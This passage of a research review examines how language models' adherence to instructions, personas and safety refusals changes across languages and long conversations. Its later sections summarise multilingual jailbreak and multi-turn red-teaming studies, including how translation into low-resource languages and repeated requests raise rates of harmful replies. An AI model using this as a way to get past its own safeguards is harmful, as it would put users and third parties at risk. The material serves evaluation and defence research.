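Trouble with long contexts is very unlikely to explain the results of Multi-IF, whose conversations last only three turns. The order of the languages doesn't fit this explanation either. Russian lost by far the most in Multi-IF but was among the better languages in ONERULER, while Chinese did badly in ONERULER but lost only slightly more than English in Multi-IF. If trouble with long contexts causes excess decay, we should expect little of it in the first ten turns and more later, especially in languages like Swahili and Sesotho.

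## Whether reply language, fluency and persona hold over many turns

Some instructions are so basic that users rarely state them. Someone who writes in Thai expects replies in Thai, and if the model switches to English at turn 15, its adherence has slipped. Researchers use the term "language drift" when replies move out of the expected language, usually into English. A program can check a reply's language fairly easily, which may be why researchers have tracked it turn by turn in several languages but haven't done so for other instructions.

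### Replies that slip into English

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapted an English customer-service test to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin. In each conversation, a simulated customer asks an AI agent for help with an airline booking, a shop order or a phone problem. The agent must follow the company's policy and use software tools to change database records. It passes if the database ends up in the right state. GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each played the agent, and Qwen3-235B always played the customer.

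The researchers translated the test in stages to find out which part caused trouble.

| Setting | Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policy and database | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English baseline | English | English | English | 62% |
| Translated dialogue | Other language | English | English | 61% |
| Translated tools | English | Other language | English | 55% |
| Everything translated | Other language | Other language | Other language | 51% |

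(The average for translated tools covers two agents instead of three, so it isn't strictly comparable.)

A program called fastText identified the language of each reply. When the conversation was in English, almost every reply was in English, even if the agent's tool descriptions were in Thai or Chinese. When the conversation was in another language, replies in the wrong language became more common as it went on. With translated dialogue, the share of these replies had a correlation of about 0.65 with turn number and reached about 12% of the agent's turns late in the conversation. With everything translated, the correlation was about 0.73 and the share reached about 7%.

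If we treat "reply in the customer's language" as an instruction, adherence seems to fall by several points in these languages and hardly at all in English. This is the most direct evidence of positive excess decay over long conversations, but it is a special case because most of the agent's lapses were into English, which can't be a lapse in an English conversation. We therefore can't infer much from it about whether a ban on bullet points would also wear off sooner in Thai.

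The correlations also don't show how far any single conversation drifted. Only long conversations have late turns, and a conversation may be long because the task is hard or because something has gone wrong. If agents used more English in those conversations from the start, the share of English would rise with turn number even if no conversation changed. This is plausible because *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that reply language can slip gradually or collapse abruptly as tasks get harder. Following the same conversations from beginning to end would help separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

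Some of the figures also conflict. With translated dialogue, the average share of replies in the right language ranged from 75% in Filipino to 82%, so at least 18% were in the wrong one. Yet the wrong-language share reached only about 12% at any turn position, and an average can't be higher than every value that goes into it. Perhaps fastText misidentified short replies or ones full of English product names, or the two calculations left out different turns. The figures with everything translated are more consistent, with 92% to 98% of replies in the right language, which is compatible with 7% being wrong in later turns.

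The agent used English most in Filipino tasks, averaging 11% of its turns per task with translated dialogue and 8% with everything translated. For the other four languages, the averages were a few percent, and in the median task the agent never used English. So most conversations stayed in the right language, while a minority contained a lot of English.

### Whether the drift affects the task

Language drift barely predicted how reliably an agent worked. Nguyen and colleagues measured reliability as the chance that an agent solves a task on all three attempts, divided by its average success rate. Across 168 runs, the rank correlation between reliability and the share of replies in the right language was 0.07, where 1 means the two always rise together. In a similar calculation with 153 runs, reply language explained less than 1% of the variation in reliability.

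Average success doesn't follow language drift either. With everything translated, Thai had one of the highest shares of replies in the right language (98%) but the lowest success rate (45%). Filipino had the lowest share (92%) but a higher success rate than Thai (51%).

However, the test would miss much of the harm that drift could do. It scores the final state of the database, so an agent that changes a booking correctly can pass even if it explains the change in English. A real customer who reads only Thai might give up, but the simulated customer is a language model that can read English.

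The small drop from 62% to 61% is some evidence that other instructions don't decay faster. The company's policy stays in English when the dialogue is translated, so in languages that need many more tokens than English, the policy should shrink faster as a share of the context. Agents still succeeded almost as often as in English, so the policy can't have lost much more of its effect on average.

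But some drops were larger than the average. On the phone problems, all three agents did worse in Thai than in English. GPT-5-mini fell from 71% to 61%, Qwen3-235B from 36% to 22%, and Kimi-K2.5 from almost 100% to 85%. We can't tell from success rates for whole tasks whether the agents misunderstood the customer, forgot the policy late in the conversation or made some other mistake.

The simulated customer also made more mistakes outside English. Nguyen and colleagues had a model judge check the GPT-5-mini conversations for critical errors, such as the customer giving the wrong information. The table shows the share of conversations with at least one critical error.

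| Setting | Agent | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
| English baseline | 38% | 21% |
| Translated dialogue | 40–48% | 22–28% |
| Everything translated | 42–52% | 23–31% |

Some of the drop in success may therefore come from the customer. The customer's mistakes also complicate the results on language drift. With translated dialogue, both sides slipped into the wrong language. fastText compared each reply with the language of the setting, not with the customer's last message, so an agent that answered an English message in English would count as drifting. But with everything translated, only about 1.5% of the customer's messages were in the wrong language, compared with 7% of the agent's later replies, so most of that drift must have started with the agent.

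Faulty translation could explain some of the larger drop to 51%. In the version used for the experiments, 19% of the product names in translated shop orders didn't match the catalogue, and all three agents did worst on shop orders when everything was translated. But languages with more mismatches didn't consistently have lower scores. Mismatches affected 28% of items in Vietnamese and 5% in Filipino, yet Qwen3-235B solved 29% of the shop tasks in Vietnamese and 26% in Filipino.

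With everything translated, agents broke a guideline about 6 times per 100 turns, roughly 1.3 times as often as in English. The published rates are given only for whole settings and domains, so they don't show whether this difference grows during a conversation. The same data could be used to check, because the judge recorded the turn of each error.

### Why models fall back on English

A reply in the wrong language can begin with a single token. At each step, a model scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one of the highest-scoring. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to these scores when a model switches language by mistake.

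The model represents its current state as a list of numbers *h*, and each token in the vocabulary has its own list *e*. The token's score is

score = ‖*h*‖ × ‖*e*‖ × cos(*h*, *e*),

where ‖*h*‖ and ‖*e*‖ are the sizes of the two lists, and the cosine measures how well the token fits the current state. Since ‖*h*‖ is the same for every token, a token can win either because it fits well or because its own list is large. Suppose a Thai token has a fit of 0.30 and a size of 1.0, while an English one has a fit of 0.27 and a size of 1.2. The English token gets the higher score (0.324 against 0.300, ignoring ‖*h*‖) even though it fits less well.

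Tokens from widely used languages tend to be larger. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the largest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 4.6% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens in other scripts. Zhang and colleagues point out that token size can't be the whole explanation, because models also confuse English with Chinese, and both have large tokens.

When Qwen3-8B slipped into the wrong language, a token in the right language was among the three most likely candidates 99% of the time, although the wrong-language token ranked first in 57% of cases. This suggests that the model usually had a suitable word available but produced another.

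*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) examined how the language of a reply emerges inside Llama 3 8B. A model computes each token in a series of layers, and the researchers estimated what it would have predicted after each one. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers whatever language the reply was in. The model normally switched to the right language in the last few layers, and when it produced the wrong language, that switch had failed. English is therefore the likely result when the switch fails, at least in models like this one.

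The best models rarely make such slips in a single reply. Zhang and colleagues asked models to translate into languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and measured how often a reply contained at least one stray Latin character. The rate was 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% for GPT-5-Chat and 5.07% for Qwen3-235B, the model that played the customer and one of the agents in *SEATauBench*.

The share of replies in the wrong language rises over a conversation only if slips become more likely or tend to persist. As an example with invented rates, suppose 1% of replies in the right language are followed by one in the wrong language, and the model returns to the right language after only 10% of wrong-language replies. If turn 1 has a 1% error rate, the share reaches 6% at turn 10 and 8% at turn 20, and levels off at 9%. A model that almost never slips in a short test could therefore drift noticeably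 over a long conversation.

Foreign-language text in the context makes a model more likely to reply in the wrong language. In *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Xu and Xie (2025) gave two small models questions and passages containing the answers. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and varied only the language of the passages. In one comparison, 92.0% of answers to Chinese questions were in Chinese when the passages were in Chinese, and 68.4% when the passages were in English.

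Most wrong-language answers were in English, even when the passages were in Arabic or Russian, so the models weren't simply copying the language of the passages. The switch often happened partway through the model's reasoning, and many of the answers still had the right meaning. Translating the wrong-language answers into the expected language raised their scores, so at least part of the problem was the choice of language rather than a failure to understand the question.

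This may be why agents in *SEATauBench* drifted most when only the dialogue was translated. They read an English policy and English tool results while talking to a customer in another language, and each new tool result added more English to the context. The English text can't explain all the drift, since the share of wrong-language replies still rose when everything was translated.

Reasoning in English could contribute too. According to *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026), Qwen3 reasoning models usually reason in English when the question is in a language other than English, Chinese or Russian. Sometimes they find the right answer but don't translate it, for example replying "green" instead of "grün" to a German question.

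### When a change of language is an error

Many multilingual people switch languages when they talk to chatbots. *Beyond Bilingual* (Bush, Minnaar and colleagues, 2026) observed 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole, Papiamentu or Papiamento. Each student had two five-minute conversations with a chatbot. The students switched languages between messages but rarely within one. English was the most common language in both conversations, but the share of messages in Spanish or the Creole rose from 15% when the topic was university life to 24% when it was local food and culture.

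A test that marked every change of language as an error would penalise a chatbot for switching when these students do. A fairer test would check whether each reply is in the language of the user's latest message, unless the user or developer has asked for something else.

Models differ in how they respond when a user switches language. In *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026) translated 182 MultiChallenge conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, then changed the language of only the final user message. When the user switched from English to another language, all five models replied in the new language 88% to 99% of the time.

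When the user switched back to English, the models behaved very differently. The table shows how often they replied in English, depending on the length of the conversation. (All the lengths are odd, which suggests that the researchers counted user messages and replies separately, so 11 messages would be about 6 turns.)

| Model | 3–5 messages | 7–9 messages | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 94% | 96% |
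| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 54% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 6% | 8% |
| Command R+ | 0% | 0.5% | 3% |

GPT-5 switched languages with the user at every conversation length, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ nearly always kept to the earlier language. Gemini 3 Pro kept to it more often in longer conversations. For a user who speaks only Hindi, this tendency would counter drift into English, because each additional Hindi turn would make a Hindi reply more likely.

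It isn't clear why longer conversations strengthened the existing language here but weakened it in *SEATauBench*. One possible reason is that Kim and colleagues used fixed conversation histories, with all the earlier replies in the expected language. In *SEATauBench*, the agent's language slips stayed in the conversation and could have led to more. The models also differed, and the customer-service agents had to use tools.

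Claude Opus 4.5 also missed some language switches that didn't involve English. It replied in the new language 81% of the time when users switched from Spanish to Arabic, but only 19% of the time when they switched from Arabic to Spanish. GPT-5 did so in at least 96% of cases for every language pair tested.

Without further instructions, we can't say that either policy is wrong, since a user who pastes in an English question may still want the answer in Spanish. But Kim and colleagues also tried the system prompt "Always respond in the language of the user's most recent message," which makes replying in the old language a clear violation. Claude Opus 4.5 still replied in English only 7.1% of the time, compared with 7.7% without the prompt, and the results for GPT-5 and Command R+ barely changed. This is a large failure of adherence, but it was already present in short conversations, so it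 mostly reflects low adherence from the start rather than decay.

Switching language had less effect on whether models completed the task. Averaged over the five models, the success rate was about 50% in conversations entirely in English and 46% in those entirely in another language. That 4-point gap is similar to English's lead on instruction retention in the written Omnilingua conversations, although the tasks here also test memory. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest gap, dropping from 50% to 40%.

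Smaller language changes are even harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues note that words such as "Python" and "iPhone" belong in many non-English replies. In the retrieval study, about 55% to 74% of the wrong-language answers that Li and colleagues classified differed mainly in how a name was written. Filipino speakers often mix English into everyday conversation, so some of the English in the Filipino results may be natural, but native speakers would need to read the replies to tell.

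### Fluency over long conversations

A model could stay in the right language but become less fluent as the conversation goes on. Its Hindi, for example, might become repetitive or ungrammatical, or begin to sound like a translation from English. No published study seems to have measured this turn by turn in several languages.

The closest evidence is about the length of single texts. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models tested write longer texts in English than in other conditions, with less variation in length when they repeat the task. If replies outside English are also shorter in ordinary conversations, the context would fill up more slowly, offsetting some of the token premium. But a short text can be fluent, so length is a weak measure of quality.

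Some researchers have measured fluency directly, but not over the course of a conversation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) scores the fluency of several versions of two Llama models from 1 to 5 in each language. These scores can show whether fluency starts at different levels across languages, but not whether it decays at different rates, which would require separate scores for early and late replies.

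### Personas in long English conversations

Developers often give a model a character or manner, such as a tutor who asks questions instead of giving answers. Persona drift is the tendency of the model's replies to move away from that character. The main studies of persona drift use English.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models in conversations of more than 100 turns. A system prompt gave each model one of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In others, the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe for shortbread. Every model received the same user messages, taken from a fixed list.

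The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and added test questions at each point, keeping the answers out of the rest of the conversation. A model judge scored how well the replies matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether the model stayed in character.

All three scores fell over the conversation, and they fell further when the user asked for practical help. The replies also became more like those of the same model with no character. The researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the two at the end than at the start. These patterns included Gaston's "Magnificent" and the phrase "As an AI". Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost some. None of the conversations exceeded the models' context windows, so the software hadn't cut off the character description.

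These models date from 2025, but newer ones drift too. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, or 14 turns. Four model judges rated how strongly the student showed symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the character description. Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 in the opening exchanges to 7.6 in the last ones.

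This is a much steeper fall than Zhu and Yuan found over 12 turns for simple rules in English. This may be because a model can obey a price limit just by not recommending expensive products, but has to keep finding ways to express a character. Once the student has described a difficult lesson, the friend may also move on to a topic that gives the student less reason to mention symptoms. A real student's rating might fall somewhat too, so the 20-point drop may not be entirely a failure to follow the instruction.

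Leins and colleagues estimated that repeating the full character description slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, compared with 22% to 27% for a short reminder to keep following it. The best method was to have another model compare recent replies with the opening ones and write specific corrections, which slowed the decline by 87%. Even then, the average rating fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The study doesn't compare languages, so it can't show whether a reminder would work as well in Hindi or whether it should be written in Hindi or English.

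A model can also drift from its default role as a helpful assistant when nobody has given it another character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this drift in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it writes. They subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual role.

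Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four topics, with another AI model playing the user. The models stayed close to their usual role when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved much further from it when the user talked about emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI.

The number of turns seemed to matter less than what the user had just written. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Earlier turns can still have an indirect effect, because the user's messages respond to them. But a conversation about code could run for 15 turns with little drift, while an emotional one could move the model away from its usual role in as many turns.

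Persona drift can move a model towards its default manner or away from it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with an assigned character return to their default manner, especially when users ask for practical help. Lu and colleagues found that models with no assigned character leave their default manner when the conversation becomes emotional or philosophical. In both cases, practical requests seem to favour the default manner. A test of persona drift therefore has to keep the topic the same in every language, or a difference in topic could be mistaken for a difference in decay.

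### Personas in other languages

No published study appears to have compared persona drift turn by turn in several languages. There is evidence that the language of a conversation affects how a model plays a role, but it comes from short tests or from studies that didn't track the role over time.

The effect doesn't always favour English. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) reports that large models play roles somewhat better in Chinese. In *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), by Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, models took on the personas of Wikipedia editors and wrote the next comment in a discussion, with similar results in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. But all five languages have plenty of training text, and each test covered only one new comment.

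Low-resource languages may be different. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026) told models to answer general-knowledge questions as an expert in the subject, and varied the language of that instruction. Llama 3 8B answered 61.8% of the questions correctly when the instruction was in English but only 33.3% when it was in Khmer. For the larger and newer Qwen3-32B, the scores were 85.6% and 85.0%. These scores measure knowledge rather than whether the model sounds like an expert, but they show that a role prompt in a low-resource language can work much less well from the first reply.

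*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) extends the work of Lu and colleagues to 30 languages other than English, including Hindi, Thai and Swahili. As the title indicates, a model's default role is represented differently inside the model in different languages. A model could therefore start a conversation closer to slipping out of its usual role in some languages, but we can't infer from this how quickly it will drift as the conversation continues.

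Simulated users could also distort a comparison between languages. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) describes conversations in which models play people with mental health problems. When the researchers changed only the persona's nationality and language, the non-English conversations contained weaker signs of the person's condition. Emotional messages seem to move models away from their usual role, so a drift test using such conversations might make models appear more stable in Hindi only because the simulated user sounded less distressed.

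## Whether safety training carries over to other languages and long conversations

A model's usual role as an assistant includes refusing to help with serious harm. We can treat this as an instruction that the developer wants the model to follow at every turn and in every language, and measure adherence as the share of harmful requests the model refuses.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly through training, whereas a ban on bullet points is an instruction in the text that gets further back as the conversation grows. Refusal could still weaken in long conversations if safety training included few of them, and it could weaken faster in Hindi if hardly any of those were in Hindi.

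Early results suggested that safety training carried over poorly to other languages. In 2023, Deng and colleagues found that models gave unsafe replies about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (cited in Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, *Minionese*, 2026). Newer results vary much more from model to model.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

An unsafe reply in Swahili can have several causes, and a simple failure rate does not separate them. The model may be weak in every language or handle Swahili badly in general. The request may be hard to recognise as harmful, or a poor translation may have hidden its meaning.

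Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. They gave 315 prompts, each in ten languages, to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Most models ran at several randomness settings, giving 61 configurations, and each configuration answered every prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million replies as safe or unsafe, and its verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93% and 97% of the time.

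In their statistical model, the probability of a safe reply is

σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other terms are:

- **θ**, the model's general robustness, and **δ**, how much more or less robust it is in this language.
- **β**, the prompt's difficulty in English.
- **γ**, the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
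- **τ**, any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language.
- **α**, how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose, using invented values, that α is 2.5, θ is 1 and β is zero. The model gives a safe reply in English 92% of the time. In a language with a γ of 0.3, this falls to 85%, and if the prompt also has a τ of 0.5 in that language, it falls to 62%. An ordinary failure rate would show only the combined 30-point difference.

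The equation alone can't separate a language's overall difficulty (γ) from the extra difficulty of individual prompts in that language (τ), because a harder language and many individually harder prompts would produce the same results. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the 40 prompts that gave the most similar results in English and the other languages, and kept τ close to zero for them.

Models didn't consistently give more unsafe replies in low-resource languages. In 22 of the 61 configurations, unsafe replies were most common in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of prompts in English but 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models usually had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

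Counting configurations makes this reversal look more widespread than it is, because different settings of one model tend to give similar results. With one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models did worst in English, and four of those were versions of Grok. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with another set of prompts that shared only four languages with the first. Again, 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53, but eight fewer were from Grok and eight more were from GPT. Whether a model is safer in English therefore seems to depend on the prompts and languages as well as the developer.

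Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, the prompt-specific gap, although native speakers found six badly mistranslated prompts among the most extreme cases. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless, and it isn't clear that a model should refuse those.

Open models show the same mixed pattern. On one test in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Olmo's rate of unsafe replies rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, while Llama was most vulnerable in English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports the opposite for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave no unsafe replies in English and some in every other language tested. But that test used only 75 prompts per language, and its 24% unsafe rate for one set of Yoruba prompts comes from six replies judged unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

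All of these tests use single requests, so they measure refusal only at the start of a conversation. Depending on the model, refusal rates in other languages can be higher than, lower than or close to those in English.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others, which suggests a shared mechanism. Studies of models' internal activations support this. Earlier researchers, whose work Ivanova recounts in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), found a single pattern of activations, called the refusal direction, that largely controls whether a model refuses. Wang and colleagues (2025) then showed that a direction taken from English, German, Chinese or Thai also controlled refusal in the other languages they tested. Safety training in English can therefore change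 how a model behaves in Thai, an effect called cross-lingual transfer.

A model whose refusal mechanism is shared across languages could still refuse less often in Khmer. It might not represent the request as harmful, or it might represent the harm but still not refuse.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that the second failure is common. They tested three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

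To test whether the models still represented the harm, the researchers first took the average activations for harmful prompts in the high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference defines a direction, and a new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along it. When the researchers removed this direction from the models' activations, the models refused less than 15% of harmful prompts in those languages, so refusal seems to depend on it.

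The score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. In most languages, including some where the model rarely refused, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower on average than they did in English. For example, if a model refuses prompts that score above 10, it would refuse a harmful request that scores 15 in English but answer the same request if it scores 8 in Khmer. This would happen even if harmless Khmer prompts scored only 1 and were easy to tell apart from the harmful one.

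Aziz and colleagues then tried to fix the problem without retraining the models. They built a small classifier, adjusted its threshold using 64 examples from each low-resource language, and strengthened the direction only for prompts the classifier labeled harmful. Refusal of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. This is good evidence that the models already contained much of the information they needed.

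The main cause of the remaining failures differed by model. For Gemma, the classifier had missed the prompt in 94% of these failures. For Qwen, the classifier had flagged the prompt in 68% of them, but the model still answered.

Refusal rates can also mislead when measured only on harmful requests. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between the two.

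Ivanova's own results fit less well with the idea that models detect harmful requests but fail to refuse them. She tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which Wang and colleagues had not covered, and compared the results with those for English and Yoruba. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests before and after she added the English refusal direction. The separation score, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how clearly harmful and harmless prompts form two clusters inside the model.

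| Language | Not refused | Not refused, English direction added | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 62% | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% | 0.065 |

In Bashkir and Tajik, harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated, and the direction extracted from English only partly restored refusal. Directions Ivanova extracted from Bashkir or Tajik had little reliable effect in any language.

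The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Two groups of prompts can overlap in most respects and still differ along one direction, so a low separation score doesn't rule out a useful harmfulness score. Adding the refusal direction makes a model more likely to refuse any request, so restoring some refusal in Bashkir doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm. Aziz and colleagues' classifier is a better test because it had to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

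Ifebi and colleagues tested three small models. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, a classifier could usually detect harm from the models' activations, even where the models often complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, it did little better than guessing in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues measured harmfulness in earlier layers, which may be why their results for Yoruba were better.

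Small models therefore probably represent harmfulness in many languages without acting on it, and barely represent it in some of the languages with the least training text. The larger models that most people use may fail differently. None of these experiments measured whether the harmfulness score falls during a conversation.

### Replies that neither help nor refuse

A model can also respond to a harmful request with nonsense, an answer to a different question or a complaint about the language. Researchers treat such a response as safe if they count harmful replies, but as a failure if they count refusals.

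The choice of measure can decide which language looks safer. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful replies 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. That makes English look almost 12 points less safe, but the models refused about 25% of the time in both groups. The difference came from failed replies, which rose from 8.2% in English to 22.0% in the other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns of a similar problem in African languages, where poorly written replies can be mistaken for refusals.

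Ivanova, by contrast, counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, so some of the 92% of Tajik replies counted as compliant may have been useless to anyone with bad intentions. Ifebi and colleagues used the same rule after removing incoherent replies, but their filter checked only language, characters and length, so an irrelevant reply in fluent Yoruba would pass.

This problem is much smaller in stronger models. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok's replies for signs that it hadn't understood the prompt and found them in only 2.2%. After they corrected for this, Grok was still 6 to 9 points less safe in English than in the low-resource languages.

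If a model's Yoruba deteriorated by turn 20 of a conversation, more of its replies could fail, and a failed reply is neither a refusal nor harmful. The model would then look safer in a study that counted only harmful replies and less safe in one that counted only refusals. A study of decay therefore has to count refusals, harmful replies and failed replies separately at each turn.

### Harmful replies over several turns

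Even if a long conversation weakened refusal equally in every language, the rate of safe replies could fall further in some languages than in others. In the invented example above, a model gave safe replies 92% of the time in English and 85% in a language with a γ of 0.3. Suppose a long conversation lowers the model's robustness by 0.3 in both. Safe replies then fall by 7 points in English, to 85%, and by 12 points in the other language, to 73%. The excess decay is 5 points, even though robustness fell by the same amount in both languages.

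Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) come closest to a turn-by-turn comparison in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. They ran five-turn conversations in seven languages with six models from 2024. One model wrote the user's messages, repeatedly asking for unsafe content on the same topic, and software translated each message and reply. A model then judged the conversations in English.

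Across the study's four larger models, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply rose from 21% at turn 1 to 36% by turn 5 in English, and from 34% to 62% in Japanese. The share that were still safe fell by 15 points in English, to 81% of its starting level, and by 28 points in Japanese, to 58% of its starting level. Both the absolute and relative drops point to faster decay in Japanese.

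Llama models don't officially support Japanese, but that doesn't explain the whole gap between Japanese and English, because other models show one too. By turn 5, Mistral Large 2 had given an unsafe reply in 58% of Japanese conversations and 40% of English ones. Command R+ had done so in 61% of Japanese conversations and 38% of English ones.

German is a more useful comparison because it started about level with English. It ended 7 points higher, which looks like more decay than in English, but more than half of that difference comes from Command R+. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no difference between German and English at turn 5.

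Singhania and colleagues suggest that safety training consists mostly of short English conversations. Their results fit that explanation, but the way they count unsafe replies makes it hard to test. Once a conversation contains an unsafe reply, they count it as unsafe for every later turn, so the share of unsafe conversations can never fall. Any steady difference between languages in the rate of unsafe replies therefore accumulates over the turns.

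We can use the same calculation as for Multi-IF to estimate how much of the Japanese result this explains. If unsafe replies had added up as they did in English, 55% of Japanese conversations would have contained one by turn 5. The actual figure was 62%, so about 7 points remain unexplained, the same as the difference in German.

A small measurement error could account for a difference of that size. Suppose models behave identically in German and English, but translation errors lead the judge to flag 2% of safe German replies as unsafe. German would then look less than 2 points worse after one turn and about 6 points worse after five.

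Unpredictable replies would have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues found that models more often gave both safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt in low-resource languages. If a model always fails on the same 5% of requests, repeating a request doesn't change the result. If it has a 5% chance of failing each time, about 23% of five-turn conversations will contain at least one unsafe reply, even though the model is no less safe at turn 5 than at turn 1.

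First failures became rarer as the conversations went on. The published increases imply that about 8% of the English conversations still safe after turn 1 failed at turn 2, but only about 3% of those still safe after turn 4 failed at turn 5, likely because the easiest cases fail early. Since this failure rate fell, a rising total is not evidence that refusal itself is weakening.

The first turn seems to matter a great deal. When a model refused the opening message, only 6.6% of conversations later contained an unsafe reply, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. Part of this difference probably arose because some of the refused messages were more obviously harmful. Singhania and colleagues also point out that the refusal stays in the context, which could make further refusals more likely, much as an early bulleted list could lead to more lists. If a model refuses fewer opening messages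 in Japanese than in English, the gap between the two languages could widen at later turns. That would count as excess decay, but training the model to refuse single harmful requests in Japanese might fix much of it.

### Translated conversations in African languages

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared English with Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa on seven commercial models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

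Harmful replies to single requests were uncommon. English had the lowest rate for every model, and only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In multi-turn conversations, the rates were far higher and English was no longer the safest language. The table shows the average share of conversations with harmful replies, first when the user's messages came from Google Translate and then when speakers of the language conducted the conversation.

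| Language | Automatic translation | Human speakers |
|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 73% | 88% |
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% |
| Kiswahili | 62% | 63% |
| isiZulu | 49% | 62% |
| isiXhosa | 46% | 58% |

The single requests and the conversations used different prompts, so the difference between their results doesn't measure decay alone. If we treated the single requests as turn 1 and the conversations as a later turn, we would find strongly *negative* excess decay, because English would start as the safest language and end as the least safe with automatic translation. But the conversations came from a collection of English ones that had already led models to give harmful replies. This raises the rate of harmful replies in long conversations generally, and probably most in English, where the original wording had worked.

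Garbled replies also make isiZulu and isiXhosa look safer. Models gave more nonsensical or unrelated replies in these two languages, and languages with better translations had higher rates of harmful replies. When human speakers took over, the rates of harmful replies rose by 12 to 13 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa. (The paper's conclusion puts the increases at about 29 and 31 points.) This suggests that some of the apparent safety came from poor translation. But the speakers also adapted their messages to the replies, and they tested only three of the seven models. The rate also rose in English, by 15 points, even though English needed no translation.

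The human results are also too variable to rank the languages. Among the three isiZulu speakers, the rate ranged from 29% to 79%, and only one person tested Kiswahili.

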